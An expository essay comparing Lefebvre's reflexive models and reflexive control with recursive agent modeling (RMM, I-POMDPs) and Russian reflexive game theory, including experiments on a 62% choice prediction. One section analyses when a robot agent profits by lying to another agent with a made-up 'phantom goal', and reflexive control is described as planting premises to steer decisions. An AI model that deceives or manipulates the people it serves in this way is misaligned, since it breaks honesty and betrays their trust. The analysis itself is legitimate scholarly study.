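# Vladimir Lefebvre's reflexive models compared with recursive agent modeling in AI

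## Lefebvre's models of a mind that contains images of itself and others

Vladimir Lefebvre (1936–2020) was a Soviet and later American mathematical psychologist. From the mid-1960s he built formal models of people who have mental images of themselves and others, where those images may contain further images. He called forming such images reflexion. Game theorists, AI researchers and psychologists in the West worked separately on much the same idea, which they usually describe as "I think that you think that I think".

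A small conflict shows what all of them have to handle. An attacker must cross a mountain range by one of two passes, and a defender has enough troops to hold only one. The northern pass is shorter, so crossing it unopposed is worth 3 to the attacker, while crossing the southern pass unopposed is worth 2. Meeting the defender is worth 0. An attacker who ignores the defender goes north, so a defender who expects this holds the north. An attacker who expects that defense goes south, and a defender who expects this in turn holds the south. Depth of reasoning is the number of layers of "I think that you think" that a side uses. According to Thomas (2004), in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, the Russian colonel S. Leonenko counted in the same way. He assigned degree zero to a side that ignores its opponent, degree one to a side that models such an opponent, and degree two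 to a side that models a degree-one opponent.

The advantage comes from reasoning exactly one layer deeper than the opponent, which requires judging correctly how deeply the opponent reasons. In the example of the two passes, a defender who credits a simple-minded attacker with two layers of reasoning will hold the south while the attacker walks through the north. Thomas's claim that the side with the higher degree has the better chance of winning is therefore not quite right.

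Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the underlying ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behavior from them. They use "order" for what others call depth. An attacker who is unsure about the defender also needs to weigh the possibilities, usually by expected utility, which is the average payoff of an action weighted by the probability of each outcome. If the attacker thinks the defender holds the north with probability p, going north has an expected utility of 3(1 − p) and going south has one of 2p. North is better as long as p is below 0.6.

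All this assumes that both sides agree on the values 3, 2 and 0. Game theory usually ensures agreement by assuming that the values are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Novikov and Chkhartishvili (2014) write in *Mathematical Models of Informational and Strategic Reflexion* that, under this assumption, all players know which game they are playing. Lefebvre was interested in cases where players lack this knowledge. His attacker may be wrong about how the defender pictures the mountains, and nothing in the setup corrects the mistake.

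Lefebvre came to the subject through military computing. Semenov (2017), in *Полифоническая персонология В.А. Лефевра и фундаментальное развитие рефлексивных наук о человеке*, recounts that he was born in Leningrad and earned a degree in physics and mathematics by correspondence from Moscow State University in 1963, while already working on military cybernetics. *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective* (Chotikul, 1986), a US Naval Postgraduate School study that draws partly on Lefebvre's own statements, describes that work. His institute, a Defense Ministry computer center, was looking for ways to optimize decisions, and his colleagues were using game theory. In 1963 Lefebvre instead proposed a system of three units, one to simulate one's own decisions, one to simulate the adversary's, and one to decide. His critics objected that a sound decision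 must guarantee a result whatever the adversary does. Lefebvre answered with the idea of reflexive control, which holds that whoever can simulate how an adversary decides can also influence the information the adversary uses to decide. In 1971 he defended what Semenov calls the first Soviet dissertation on reflexion in engineering psychology. He emigrated to the United States in 1974 and later worked at the University of California, Irvine.

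Reflexive control is steering someone's decision by supplying the premises from which they will make it. In Lefebvre's wording, which Thomas quotes, one enemy transmits to another "the reasons or bases for making decisions". A defender who wants the attacker to go south can light many campfires at the northern pass. The attacker counts the fires, raises p above 0.6, and calculates that going south is better. The premise can be true or false under this definition, so a defender who really has troops in the north and lets the attacker see them is also using reflexive control. The examples in the older literature mostly involve deception, though. A passage that Chotikul quotes lists provocation, intrigue and disguise, and describes any deceitful movement as an achievement of reflexive control. Her own list of methods includes giving false information about the situation, but also planting a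 goal in the opponent, a doctrine (a rule for solving problems of a certain kind), or a finished decision.

### Reflexive polynomials

Lefebvre invented an algebra to keep track of who pictures what. He introduced it by describing a room full of crooked mirrors, each standing for a person, in which somebody drops a pencil. Each mirror shows a distorted image of the fall. It also shows the other mirrors, distorting their images again.

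*Multi-layer Analysis of IoT-based Systems* (Nardelli and Kühnlenz, 2017) summarizes the notation from Lefebvre's book *The Structure of Awareness*. T stands for the situation itself, and Tx is X's picture of the situation. A further letter adds a picture of that picture. The last letter always names the person who holds the picture, so Txy is Y's picture of X's picture of the situation, and Tyx is X's picture of Y's picture. Plus signs join everything that exists in a given conflict into one polynomial.

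Polynomials grow through what Lefebvre called the operator of awareness. When X becomes aware of what is going on, one multiplies the polynomial by (1 + x). The 1 keeps everything that was there before, and the x adds X's picture of all of it. From the bare situation T, this gives T + Tx. If Y now becomes aware in turn, the next step is

(T + Tx) * (1 + y) = T + Tx + Ty + Txy.

With X as the attacker and Y as the defender, the four terms read as follows:

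- T is the situation, with its two passes and the troops.
- Tx is the attacker's picture of the passes and the troops.
- Ty is the defender's picture of the same things.
- Txy is the defender's picture of how the attacker sees them.

Tyx is not among them because the attacker became aware when there were only the mountains to picture, and so has no image of how things look to the defender. If the defender had become aware first, the result would have been T + Ty + Tx + Tyx, and the attacker would have had an image of the defender's view. The order of the factors determines which side has an image of the other's view, so multiplication in this algebra is not commutative.

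Both sides can also take a step together, represented by the operator (1 + x + y). The first step gives T + Tx + Ty. The second adds Txy and Tyx, along with Txx and Tyy, in which each side pictures its own picture. Lefebvre's term "reflexion" covers these self-images as well as images of others. The coefficients are Boolean, so a term is either present or absent, and one that appears twice counts once. The polynomial therefore has 3 terms after one joint step, 7 after two and 15 after three. The number of terms a person must keep in mind roughly doubles with each further step.

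Nardelli and Kühnlenz use poker to show what the notation can record. Four players who have never met begin with only a picture of the rules and the visible cards. After a few hands, X forms a view of Y from Y's aggressive betting, which adds the term Tyx to the polynomial. If Y has been betting that way to give X this view, and notices that X now holds it, the polynomial gains Tyxy, Y's picture of X's picture of Y's picture. Y can then exploit X's view, and bluffing depends on nested pictures of this kind.

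The polynomial does not show whether X's view is right. The algebra records only that a picture exists, so Tyx is the same term whether X has read Y correctly or been deceived. It also contains no payoffs or probabilities, and no rule for deriving a move from a set of pictures. In *Introreflective analysis* (1977), Lefebvre used the polynomials to represent a person's inner world and to model the simplest aspects of the subconscious and of obsession. But the lack of a rule for deriving moves matters a great deal for conflicts between people, because a reader who knows the polynomial of the two passes still cannot work out where the attacker will go. Lefebvre had introduced the term "reflexive games" in 1965, and Novikov and Chkhartishvili judge that his publications on them discussed the effects of reflexion qualitatively, without a general solution concept. They designed their own reflexive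 games to supply one.

### Choosing between a positive and a negative option

Lefebvre's later models do predict choices, and they arose from a different question. In *Algebra of Conscience* (1982), he described two ethical systems. Adherents of the first regard a compromise between good and evil as evil, while adherents of the second regard it as good. According to Lefebvre, the first group is more willing to compromise with an opponent, and the second is more willing to fight to the end. The mathematics developed around this work concerns one person choosing between a good option and a bad one.

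Lefebvre and Adams-Webber, in *Functions of Fast Reflexion in Bipolar Choice*, set out the model in its mature form. The person chooses between a positive option A and a negative option B. Every quantity lies between 0 and 1:

- x1 is the pressure of the world toward A at the moment of choice.
- x2 is the pressure toward A that the person expects from past experience.
- x3 is the person's intention to choose A.
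- X1 is the person's readiness to choose A, read as the probability that they will do so.

The main equation is

X1 = x1 + (1 − x1)(1 − x2)x3.

This can be read as a formula for behavior. The world's current pressure toward A counts in full, and intention counts only to the extent that both current and expected pressure toward A are absent. If x1 is 1, the person chooses A whatever they intend. If x2 is 1, X1 equals x1, and intention again has no effect. The two authors call such choices automatic. The choice is deliberate only when x1 and x2 are both 0, which makes X1 equal to x3.

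Lefebvre saw more in the formula than this. Take the function F(x,y) = 1 − y + xy, and put it inside itself:

X1 = F(x1, F(x2, x3)).

This is the same equation. If X2 is the inner part, then X2 = 1 − x3 + x2x3, so 1 − X2 = (1 − x2)x3. The outer part, 1 − X2 + x1X2, can be rearranged as x1 + (1 − x1)(1 − X2), and substituting for 1 − X2 gives the main equation. Lefebvre and Adams-Webber read the first variable of F as what a person perceives and the second as the person's image of themselves. On this reading, X2 is the image of the self. It is computed by the same function as the person's real behavior and has its own input, x2, and its own simpler self-image, x3. The intention therefore also serves as what they call a model of the self.

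Lefebvre and Adams-Webber illustrate the point with a moral case. Someone intends to do good (x3 = 1) while the world presses toward the bad act (x1 = 0). If the person expected the world to press toward good (x2 = 1), the self-image is F(1,1) = 1 and the readiness to do good is F(0,1) = 0. The person sees themselves as good and does the bad thing. The next time, the person expects the pressure toward bad, so x2 = 0. Now the self-image is F(0,1) = 0 and the readiness is F(0,0) = 1, so the person sees themselves as bad and does the good thing. Lefebvre and Adams-Webber compare the self-image to a conscience, since people who notice they are about to do wrong feel a pang of conscience and refuse.

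The story is attractive, and something like it does happen to people, but the algebra behind it is thin. With x1 = 0 and x3 = 1, the main equation reduces to X1 = 1 − x2, so the only effect of conscience here is that the person does the opposite of what they expected the world to demand. The function also gives an odd result for a person with no intention of doing good at all (x3 = 0). Their self-image F(x2,0) is 1 whatever they expect, so they always see themselves as good, and they do whatever the world presses them to do. Some people may be like that, but the model implies that everyone with no intention of doing good is.

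Lefebvre's strongest argument for the nested reading is a theorem that there is exactly one way to write the main equation as a function placed inside itself. If a function K of two variables, with values between 0 and 1, satisfies K(x1, K(x2, x3)) = x1 + (1 − x1)(1 − x2)x3 for all values of the variables, then K must be F.

The theorem does not show that people hold such an image. It assumes the main equation and requires the inner and outer functions to be the same, and neither assumption is a finding about minds. Without the second assumption, it is easy to decompose the equation in other ways. For example, one can first compute h = (1 − x2)x3, interpreted as the intention that remains after accounting for expectation, and then combine it with x1 to get x1 + (1 − x1)h. This gives the same predictions without a self-image. So even if the main equation described behavior perfectly, a psychologist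 could not infer the mind's internal structure from it.

Lefebvre and Adams-Webber claim that a process they call fast reflexion takes place in the mind. They attribute it to an inborn processor that runs within one or two milliseconds, outside the control of the will. They say explicitly that it is not a chain of the form "I think that he thinks that I think", which they regard as a purely linguistic structure. This makes the model very different from the polynomials and the example of the two commanders at their passes. In its simplest form it contains no other person, only the world, the self and the self's image.

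The model is also hard to refute, because the person applying it chooses the values of the variables. Lefebvre and Adams-Webber discuss an experiment by the psychologists Wegner and Wheatley in which people answered trivial questions with their fingers under those of a partner, whose muscle movements they were supposed to read. The partner could not hear the questions, yet 87% of the answers were right. Lefebvre and Adams-Webber set x1 and x2 to 1 because everything pressed toward the truth, and with these values the model makes the right answers automatic. They then consider people who grow bored with trivial questions and start to answer wrongly on purpose. For these people, they say, lying has become the positive option, so x1 and x2 are now 0 and the choice is deliberate. The model can therefore fit both kinds of answer, but only after one knows which occurred. It faces harder tests where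 its authors fix the variables in advance, above all in its prediction that under certain conditions people will choose the positive option about 62% of the time.

### Reflexive game theory for groups

In the 1990s Lefebvre returned to studying groups. His *Sketch of Reflexive Game Theory* (1998) proposed a theory to predict what agents actually choose, whereas classical game theory looks for the best decision. He replaced the rule that each player maximizes their own payoff with a ban on egoism, under which a member of a group may pursue personal goals but may not harm the group as a whole. Semenov puts this principle on a par with the guaranteed result of classical game theory, the standard that Lefebvre's critics had held up to him in 1963.

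*The Inverse Task of the Reflexive Game Theory* (2010), by the computer scientist Sergey Tarasenko, gives the clearest worked account. An analyst first lists the possible actions. If the members of the group are firms, these might be cutting prices (α) and advertising (β), and each firm can choose α, β, both or neither. The analyst then draws a graph in which a line between each pair of members represents either alliance or conflict. To turn the graph into a formula, the analyst writes alliance as multiplication (the actions two sets share) and conflict as addition (the actions in either set). If firms a and b are allies and both are in conflict with firm c, the formula is ab + c. Every graph of three members has such a formula, but some larger graphs do not. The analyst must then drop members one at a time, according to how much they matter to the person under study, until the remaining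 graph has a formula.

In the next step, each member has an image of the whole group, with images of the group's parts above it and images of those parts' parts above them. These higher layers are written as exponents and evaluated by the rule that P with exponent W equals P + not-W. This rule is the function F again, because 1 − y + xy is the same as "x or not y" when the variables can only be 0 or 1. For ab + c, the exponents cancel. The part ab, with its own parts a and b above it, becomes ab + not-(ab), which is the full set of actions, and an exponent equal to the full set changes nothing. The formula therefore remains ab + c, and the layers of images have no effect on anybody's choice in this group. They do have an effect in other groups. If a is allied with both b and c, who are in conflict with each other, the formula a(b + c) becomes a(b + c) + not-a.

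Every member's choice must equal the resulting expression, so firm a's choice satisfies a = ab + c. The letters b and c now stand for what those firms urge a to do. The analyst reads them from an influence matrix, a table in which each row lists what one member urges each of the others to do. Solving the equation gives an interval of allowed choices. Firm a must choose at least everything that c urges, and at most everything that b or c urges. If b urges price cuts and c urges advertising, a will either only advertise or advertise and cut prices.

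It is strange that the rival sets the minimum here while the ally only widens the range. The result for the other group, in which a has two allies, is stranger. If both allies urge advertising, the equation for a has no solution, and the theory predicts that a cannot decide, a state called frustration. If one urges advertising and the other price cuts, a does both. Agreement among friends would not normally paralyze someone, though real groups may sometimes behave this way. Tarasenko presents the result as a worked example, without data from any actual group.

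The equations reflect the ban on egoism. Each member's choice must equal the same expression, built from the relations of the whole group, and no member has a payoff of their own. Tarasenko (2015), in *Socializing Autonomous Units with the Reflexive Game Theory and Resonate-and-Fire neurons*, considers this the main difference from game theory, which he describes as based on pure egoism. He hopes the ban will give groups of robots human sensitivity instead of cold rationality. The theory contains neither utilities nor probabilities, so expected utility cannot be calculated.

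The equations can be used to find the choice that given influences produce, which is the forward task, or to find the influences that will produce a desired choice, which Tarasenko calls the inverse task. Suppose c wants firm a to cut prices and do nothing else. The lower and upper ends of a's interval must then both equal α. The lower end is whatever c urges, so c must urge price cuts. The upper end is everything that b or c urges, so b must urge price cuts or nothing. If b urges advertising, a may cut prices alone or do both, so c can no longer guarantee the outcome it wants.

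Tarasenko calls the solutions strategies of reflexive control, and they fit the definition because a reaches the wanted choice by solving a's own equation. He intends helpful uses, such as a robot that talks people out of a risky action instead of restraining them by force. To calculate a strategy, the controller must know who a thinks is allied with whom, and must either control b's influence or be able to rely on it. The method also requires a target who does not think about the controller. Firm a's equation includes what c urges but not why, so within these equations a cannot suspect c of wanting the price cut and discount the advice. The older notation could represent that suspicion with an ordinary term for a's picture of c's picture of a.

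## Formal theory: nested images and agents that maximize expected utility

Lefebvre's polynomials lack a rule for choosing a move based on a set of pictures. In the early 1990s the computer scientists Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Edmund Durfee developed such a rule for robots that had to coordinate their work in a nuclear reactor. In their Recursive Modeling Method (RMM), each agent has its own payoffs and chooses the action that maximizes its expected utility by solving nested payoff tables from the deepest layer up.

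### The Recursive Modeling Method

*A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling* (Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee, 1995) explains the method with two robot vehicles, R1 and R2, surveying a hazardous site. Information from a low observation point, P1, is worth 2, and information from a higher one, P2, is worth 4. Each robot can make one observation. Its utility is the value of everything that either robot finds out, minus a deduction for its own trip. R1's deduction is 1 for going to P1 and 2 for going to P2, while R2's is 2 for P1 and 1 for P2.

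The first step is to write down R1's payoff table, which gives R1's payoff for every combination of actions:

| R1's action | R2 goes to P1 | R2 goes to P2 | R2 stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to P1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Go to P2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay put | 2 | 4 | 0 |

If both robots go to P2, for example, they collect the same information twice, so R1 gets 4 − 2 = 2.

R1's best action depends on what R2 does. R1 therefore needs one or more models of R2, each with a probability of being the right one, and these probabilities must add up to 1. A model can take one of three forms:

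- An intentional model treats R2 as a rational agent. It contains R2's own payoff table and R2's own models of R1, so the whole structure repeats inside it.
- A sub-intentional model predicts R2 from its design or from the laws of physics. If R2 might be a piece of furniture, the prediction is that it will stay where it is.
- A no-information model gives each of R2's actions the same probability.

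In the example, trees stand between R2 and P2, and R1 assigns a probability of 0.1 to R2 being able to see through them. R1 therefore needs two intentional models of R2, one in which R2 knows about P2 and one in which it does not. R1 does not know how R2 models it, so both models end in a no-information model of R1.

The solution starts at that deepest layer. An R2 that cannot see P2 considers only going to P1 and staying put, and assumes R1 is equally likely to do either. Going to P1 would give it 0 in both cases. Staying put would give it 2 if R1 goes to P1 and 0 otherwise, an average of 1, so it stays put. An R2 that can see P2 assumes R1's three actions are equally likely. Going to P2 would give it an average of about 3.7, more than either alternative, so it goes there.

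R1 can now combine the two predictions. R2 will go to P2 with probability 0.1 and stay put with probability 0.9, which gives R1 these expected utilities:

- Go to P1: 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4
- Go to P2: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2
- Stay put: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.4

R1 should go to P2, but thinner trees could change the answer. If R2 sees P2 with probability q, going to P1 is worth 1 + 4q to R1, so P1 becomes the better choice once q exceeds 0.25.

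An intentional model always contains further models, so the nesting has to stop somewhere. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee argue that it stops by itself, because a real agent eventually runs out of information about what others think that others think. At that point the agent uses a no-information model. They contrast this with game theory, where theorists usually look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is the best reply to the others. To recommend an equilibrium, a theorist normally has to assume common knowledge of the game and of the players' rationality, and there may be several equilibria with no basis for choosing between them. RMM needs no common knowledge and derives a recommended action from whatever the agent knows.

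The no-information model is a weak point, though, because equal probabilities depend on how one lists the actions. In the example of the two mountain passes, suppose the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. A defender who gives north and south equal probability expects to lose 1 by holding the north and 1.5 by holding the south, and so holds the north. Now suppose the southern pass has two trails and the defender lists them separately. The terrain is the same, but each of the three routes now has a probability of one third. The expected loss is about 1.3 from holding the north and 1 from holding the south, so the defender holds the south. An attacker who models this defender also switches passes, and so does every agent in the layers above.

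### A lie that works even on a skeptic

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee also used RMM to work out when an agent benefits from lying. Their 1993 paper *Toward a Theory of Honesty and Trust Among Communicating Autonomous Agents* contains an example with a "phantom goal". Two robots, R1 and R2, face one job that either could do, and each would rather leave it to the other. If R1 stays put, it gets 10 when R2 does the job and nothing when R2 also stays put.

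Before the robots communicate, R1 cannot predict R2. If R2 expects R1 to stay put, R2 does the job. If R2 looks one layer deeper and expects R1 to do the job, R2 stays put. Each added layer reverses the prediction. The early version of RMM dealt with this by treating the alternating options as equally likely, so R1 expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 from staying put. In their 1995 paper, Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee themselves called the earlier ways of escaping such cycles ad hoc.

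R1 now tells R2 that it is leaving to do another job elsewhere, but that job does not exist. If R2 believes the message, it expects R1 to be busy and does the real job itself. If R2 does not believe the message, it infers from the lie that R1 is counting on it to do the work and will stay put, so R2 again does the job. R1 gets 10 in either case.

If R2 believes the story, this is deception, since R1 gains by causing a false belief. If R2 sees through it, R1 has still manipulated R2, but R2 holds no false belief about the other job. The result depends on R1 having only one move. If R2 could wait, and expected R1 to come back and check on the job, it might call the bluff.

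Another lie in the same paper lacks this advantage. In that case, R2's best action depends on whether it believes R1, and the analysis does not determine whether it should. RMM can therefore show that a particular lie is safe for the liar, but it does not resolve every case.

### Interactive POMDPs

RMM covers a single decision. An agent that meets the same opponent repeatedly also needs to learn from its observations and plan ahead. The standard model of this for a single agent is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent cannot see the state of the world directly, so it assigns probabilities to the possible states, updates them after each observation, and considers future payoffs when choosing actions. In 2005 Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi extended this model to several agents in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, calling the result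 an interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP.

Their main change is to replace the state with an interactive state, a pair (s, m), where s is a state of the physical world and m is a model of the other agent. If m is an intentional model, it includes the other agent's beliefs and payoffs, and what that agent can do and observe. An agent assigns probabilities to these pairs. Since the other agent's beliefs may also be probabilities over pairs, the nesting is the same as in RMM.

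After each move, the agent updates its beliefs in four steps:

1. It works out what the other agent would have done under each model.
2. It works out how the two actions together could have changed the physical world.
3. For each possible change, it considers what the other agent may have observed, and carries out the other agent's own belief update for each of those observations.
4. It weights the results by how well they fit its own observation, and rescales them so that the probabilities add up to 1.

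The third step has no counterpart in an ordinary POMDP. For example, suppose the attacker crosses the mountains every year, and last year went south while the defender held the north. The defender's lookouts notice a southern crossing with probability 0.7. The defender will hold the south this year if the lookouts noticed last year's crossing, and the north again if they missed it. The attacker runs the defender's update once for each case and concludes that the north is held with probability 0.3. Going north is then worth 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, and going south is worth 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

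The attacker could also have planned for this. If its troops had marched south so noisily that the lookouts were sure to notice, the defender would certainly hold the south this year, and going north would be worth 3. The noise would gain the attacker an extra 0.9 a year later, only because of what the defender concludes from it.

This is Lefebvre's reflexive control, but here it follows from ordinary planning. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no agent can directly observe or alter another's model, so an agent can influence another's beliefs only by changing what the other is likely to observe, for example by lighting campfires at a pass. Gmytrasiewicz and Adhikari later added messages to the framework as another type of action in *Optimal Sequential Planning for Communicative Actions*. Other researchers have since used I-POMDPs to study deception.

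In the finitely nested version, the nesting stops at level 0. A level-0 agent has beliefs about the physical world only, and treats the effects of other agents' actions as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 agents, and so on. If an agent considers M models at each level, solving a problem with l levels takes about as much computation as solving M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, going from two levels to three raises the number of POMDPs from 100 to 1,000.

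Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce computation by tracking a random sample of beliefs at each level instead of every possible belief. Sampling reduces the number of beliefs to track, but not the number of possible plans, which also grows quickly.

### How the models differ from Lefebvre's

| | Lefebvre's polynomials | Lefebvre's choice formula | RMM and I-POMDPs |
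|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | None | None, only pressures and an intention | Each agent has its own |
| Probabilities | None | The result is the probability of choosing the positive option | Attached to models and, in I-POMDPs, to states of the world |
| Learning | A new term appears when someone becomes aware | Past experience enters as one number | None in RMM, updating after each observation in I-POMDPs |
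| Self-image | Yes | Yes | Only inside the model of another agent |
| Where nesting stops | Where the analyst stops | At the person's intention | Where information runs out, or at a chosen level |
| Aim | Description | Prediction | Prescription |

Lefebvre wanted to predict what people actually choose, while Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee asked what an agent should do. These aims overlap because R1 must predict what R2 will do to work out what R1 should do. An intentional model makes that prediction by assuming that R2 does what it should. If R2 is a person who does not maximize expected utility, R1's calculation starts from a wrong prediction and may recommend a bad action.

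A sub-intentional model in RMM may use any technique that yields probabilities for R2's actions, and Lefebvre's choice formula does so for a choice between two options. An engineer could therefore put the formula at the bottom of an RMM structure if experiments showed that it predicts people well. His theory for groups doesn't meet this requirement, because it usually yields a range of allowed choices without giving a probability for each.

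Lefebvre's self-image is harder to reconcile with RMM. In RMM an agent models only other agents, and its own image appears only where another agent is modeling it. R1 can represent what R2 thinks of R1, but not what R1 thinks of itself. RMM therefore cannot represent Lefebvre's example of a person who sees themselves as good while doing a bad thing.

### Reflexive games

The Russian mathematicians Dmitry Novikov and Alexander Chkhartishvili took Lefebvre's term "reflexive games" and built a theory with payoffs around it. Novikov, Korepanov and Chkhartishvili (2018), in *Reflexion in mathematical models of decision-making*, distinguish informational reflexion, which is reasoning about facts and what others believe about them, from strategic reflexion, which is reasoning about how others make their decisions. In the example of the two passes, both sides agree on the facts, so all their reasoning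 is strategic. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, which psychologists and economists test in experiments, also belong to strategic reflexion. The new concepts in the Russian theory mostly concern informational reflexion.

The theory starts from an uncertain quantity θ that affects everyone's payoffs. Agent 1's belief about it is θ₁, agent 1's belief about agent 2's belief is θ₁₂, and so on. These beliefs form a tree. Each is a single value, held with certainty, and may be wrong. The notation is Lefebvre's with the letters reversed and a number attached to each picture, so his Txy, Y's picture of X's picture, becomes θyx.

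Novikov and colleagues also add an axiom of self-awareness, which makes an agent's belief about its own belief the same as the belief itself. This removes the self-images that Lefebvre's algebra allowed. For two people, successive joint steps now give 3, 5 and 7 terms instead of Lefebvre's 3, 7 and 15, because each further step adds only one new chain of images per person. This makes the theory easier to compute, but it cannot represent a person who is mistaken about their own beliefs.

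A phantom agent is an agent that exists only in another agent's mind but affects what that agent does. Suppose two firms are each deciding whether to open a shop in a town. Opening costs 4. The town's trade is worth θ, and the firms split it equally if both open. In fact θ is 6, and both firms know this, but each thinks that the other takes it to be common knowledge that θ is 10. Firm 1 therefore imagines a phantom firm 2 that would open whatever firm 1 did, since even half the trade would bring it 5 − 4 = 1. Firm 1 would lose 1 by opening against this rival, so it stays out. Firm 2 reasons the same way about firm 1. Neither firm opens, although a single shop would have made a profit of 2.

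These choices form an informational equilibrium, in which every agent, real or phantom, chooses its best response to what it expects the others to do. Agents with the same beliefs must choose the same action, and the tree must contain only finitely many different agents. If all the beliefs are common knowledge, an informational equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own action.

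Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, calls an informational equilibrium stable if the agents observe the results they expected. The shops' equilibrium is unstable, because each firm expected its rival to open and neither did. Suppose instead that both firms believe θ is 3 and take this to be common knowledge. Neither opens, and neither expects the other to open, so nothing they see contradicts their beliefs. This equilibrium is stable but false, because with accurate beliefs either firm would gain by opening while the other stayed out. Novikov (2005), in *Game-Theoretical Models of Team Building*, found that teams can similarly remain stable even when their members hold false beliefs about one another, as long as those beliefs are consistent.

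The distinction matters for reflexive control. A controller chooses the tree of beliefs that leads to the best equilibrium for the controller, and may also require that equilibrium to be stable. A third firm that wants to keep the town to itself could spread either of the two false beliefs. The firms would stop believing that the rival is too optimistic as soon as they looked at the street, but they could go on believing for years that the town is poor. The theory does little to explain how they would come to believe either one. Novikov notes that agents in these models accept the controller's message without asking why the controller sent it, much as the firms in Lefebvre's group theory do.

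Reflexive games connect the two traditions by keeping Lefebvre's nested and possibly false images while giving every agent a payoff to maximize. According to Novikov, Chkhartishvili showed how to translate them into Bayesian games, the standard Western models of players with private information. Each real or phantom agent becomes a type of player who is certain of one set of beliefs. The main loss compared with RMM is that an agent in the basic reflexive game has exactly one image of each opponent and cannot doubt it, whereas R1 could give a probability of 0.1 to an R2 that sees through the trees. In later versions, agents consider several possible worlds and drop those that their observations rule out.

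Novikov also reports a limit on useful depth, citing his book with Chkhartishvili without giving a proof. In two-person games that meet a technical condition called stationarity, the greatest rational depth of reasoning is two, and deeper reasoning does not enlarge the set of outcomes a controller can bring about. The example of the two passes suggests why such a limit could exist. The attacker's first two depths of reasoning already produce both possible moves, and more layers only repeat them, so a controller gains no new options by planting deeper beliefs. The attacker can still lose by choosing the wrong depth.

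By contrast, some Western results imply that even very deep layers matter. In the "email game", two players confirm a message back and forth, and any confirmation may get lost. However many confirmations arrive, the players act differently than they would if the message were common knowledge. Novikov sees no contradiction, because the results rest on different conditions, but he lists the exact boundary between them as an open problem.

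### Who was first

Novikov's 2026 survey also dates Lefebvre's first work on the logic of reflexive games to 1965, two years before the economist John Harsanyi introduced Bayesian games. *В.А. Лефевру — 80* (2016), an anniversary note in a Russian psychology journal, dates Lefebvre's models of strategic conflict to the mid-1960s. But Harsanyi supplied a way to solve his games, while Lefebvre's models, according to Novikov, had no payoff functions or equilibrium. Novikov describes the two lines of work as parallel and says economic game theorists almost never cite Lefebvre's models.

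Novikov has a stake in this comparison. He directs the Moscow institute that is home to one of the two schools his survey compares, and he credits himself and Chkhartishvili with the first rigorous theory of reflexive games. Their contribution looks larger if there was less mathematics in Lefebvre's work.

Novikov's statement about payoffs seems too broad. In 1969 Lefebvre published an article with P. V. Baranov and V. E. Lepsky whose title translates as "Inner currency in reflexive games". Smirnov and Tereshchenko (2018), in *Modeling of inner currency in reflexive games with multi-criteria payoff functions*, extend Lefebvre's setting to players who care about several things at once, and estimate an opponent's inner currency by weighting the opponent's criteria. *The procedure for computing the local currency in reflexive games*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, describes this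 as a rethinking of Lefebvre's original problem to allow for ambiguity in the players' interests. An inner currency of this kind is a scale for what an opponent values, which comes close to a payoff function. Novikov's description therefore fits the polynomials better than it fits Lefebvre's 1960s work as a whole. A scale of values does not by itself yield an equilibrium, so the 1969 article gives no reason to doubt the other half of Novikov's statement.

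## Experiments on how people model themselves and others

Lefebvre's choice formula is hard to refute when its user picks the variables' values case by case. But Lefebvre and Adams-Webber also describe a situation in which general rules set the values, so the formula yields a number that an experiment could contradict. In this situation, a person must say whether a quality applies to something, such as whether an acquaintance is strong or weak, without a usable criterion. The model predicts that people will give the positive answer about 62% of the time.

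### The 62% prediction

Three assumptions lead to this number:

- The world presses equally toward both answers, so x1 = 1/2.
- The person expects the world to press toward the positive answer exactly as strongly as they are ready to give it, so x2 = X1.
- The person's intention matches what they will really do, so x3 = X1.

With X written for X1, the main equation becomes

X = 1/2 + 1/2(1 − X)X,

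which simplifies to X² + X − 1 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Mathematicians call this number the golden section.

If people have decided in advance how they will judge, x3 no longer has to equal X1. The other two assumptions then give X = (1 + x3)/(2 + x3). Surprisingly, this predicts that people who intend to judge only positively (x3 = 1) will give the positive answer only two thirds of the time (X = 2/3), and that people who intend to judge only negatively (x3 = 0) will still give it half the time (X = 1/2).

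In the early 1970s, Adams-Webber and the psychologist John Benjafield repeatedly found that when people chose between two opposite adjectives to describe their acquaintances, they picked the positive one 62% of the time. In 1976 they suggested that the true value might be the golden section. Lefebvre derived that value from his model in 1985, so the original finding can't count as a successful prediction of the model.

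Lefebvre looked for further evidence in experiments on "mere exposure", the tendency to prefer things one has encountered before. Participants saw patterns for a few milliseconds, too briefly to memorize them consciously, and later chose between an old pattern and a new one. Lefebvre reasoned that the earlier exposure had made the old pattern the positive option, so people should choose it 62% of the time. In the nine results he collected from four publications, participants chose the old pattern between 60% and 66% of the time, with an average of 62.2%.

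That is a close match, but Lefebvre chose and interpreted these studies after they had been published. Nothing in the model determines in advance which option is positive. Lefebvre and Adams-Webber give the example of someone who has bought a defective watch, for whom "failure" is the positive pole and "success" the negative one. If people had preferred the new patterns 62% of the time, one could have called novelty positive.

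A simpler explanation also fits. If a faint memory trace decides 24% of the choices and people guess in the rest, they will choose the old pattern 62% of the time. The 24% is a free parameter, so this explanation doesn't predict a specific preference, but it does suggest that the preference should grow with exposure time even while people still recognize nothing. Lefebvre's model keeps the preference at 0.62 regardless of exposure time. An experiment that varied exposure time could separate the two explanations, but it would need nearly 3,000 independent choices to distinguish 0.618 from 0.60 with the usual 95% confidence.

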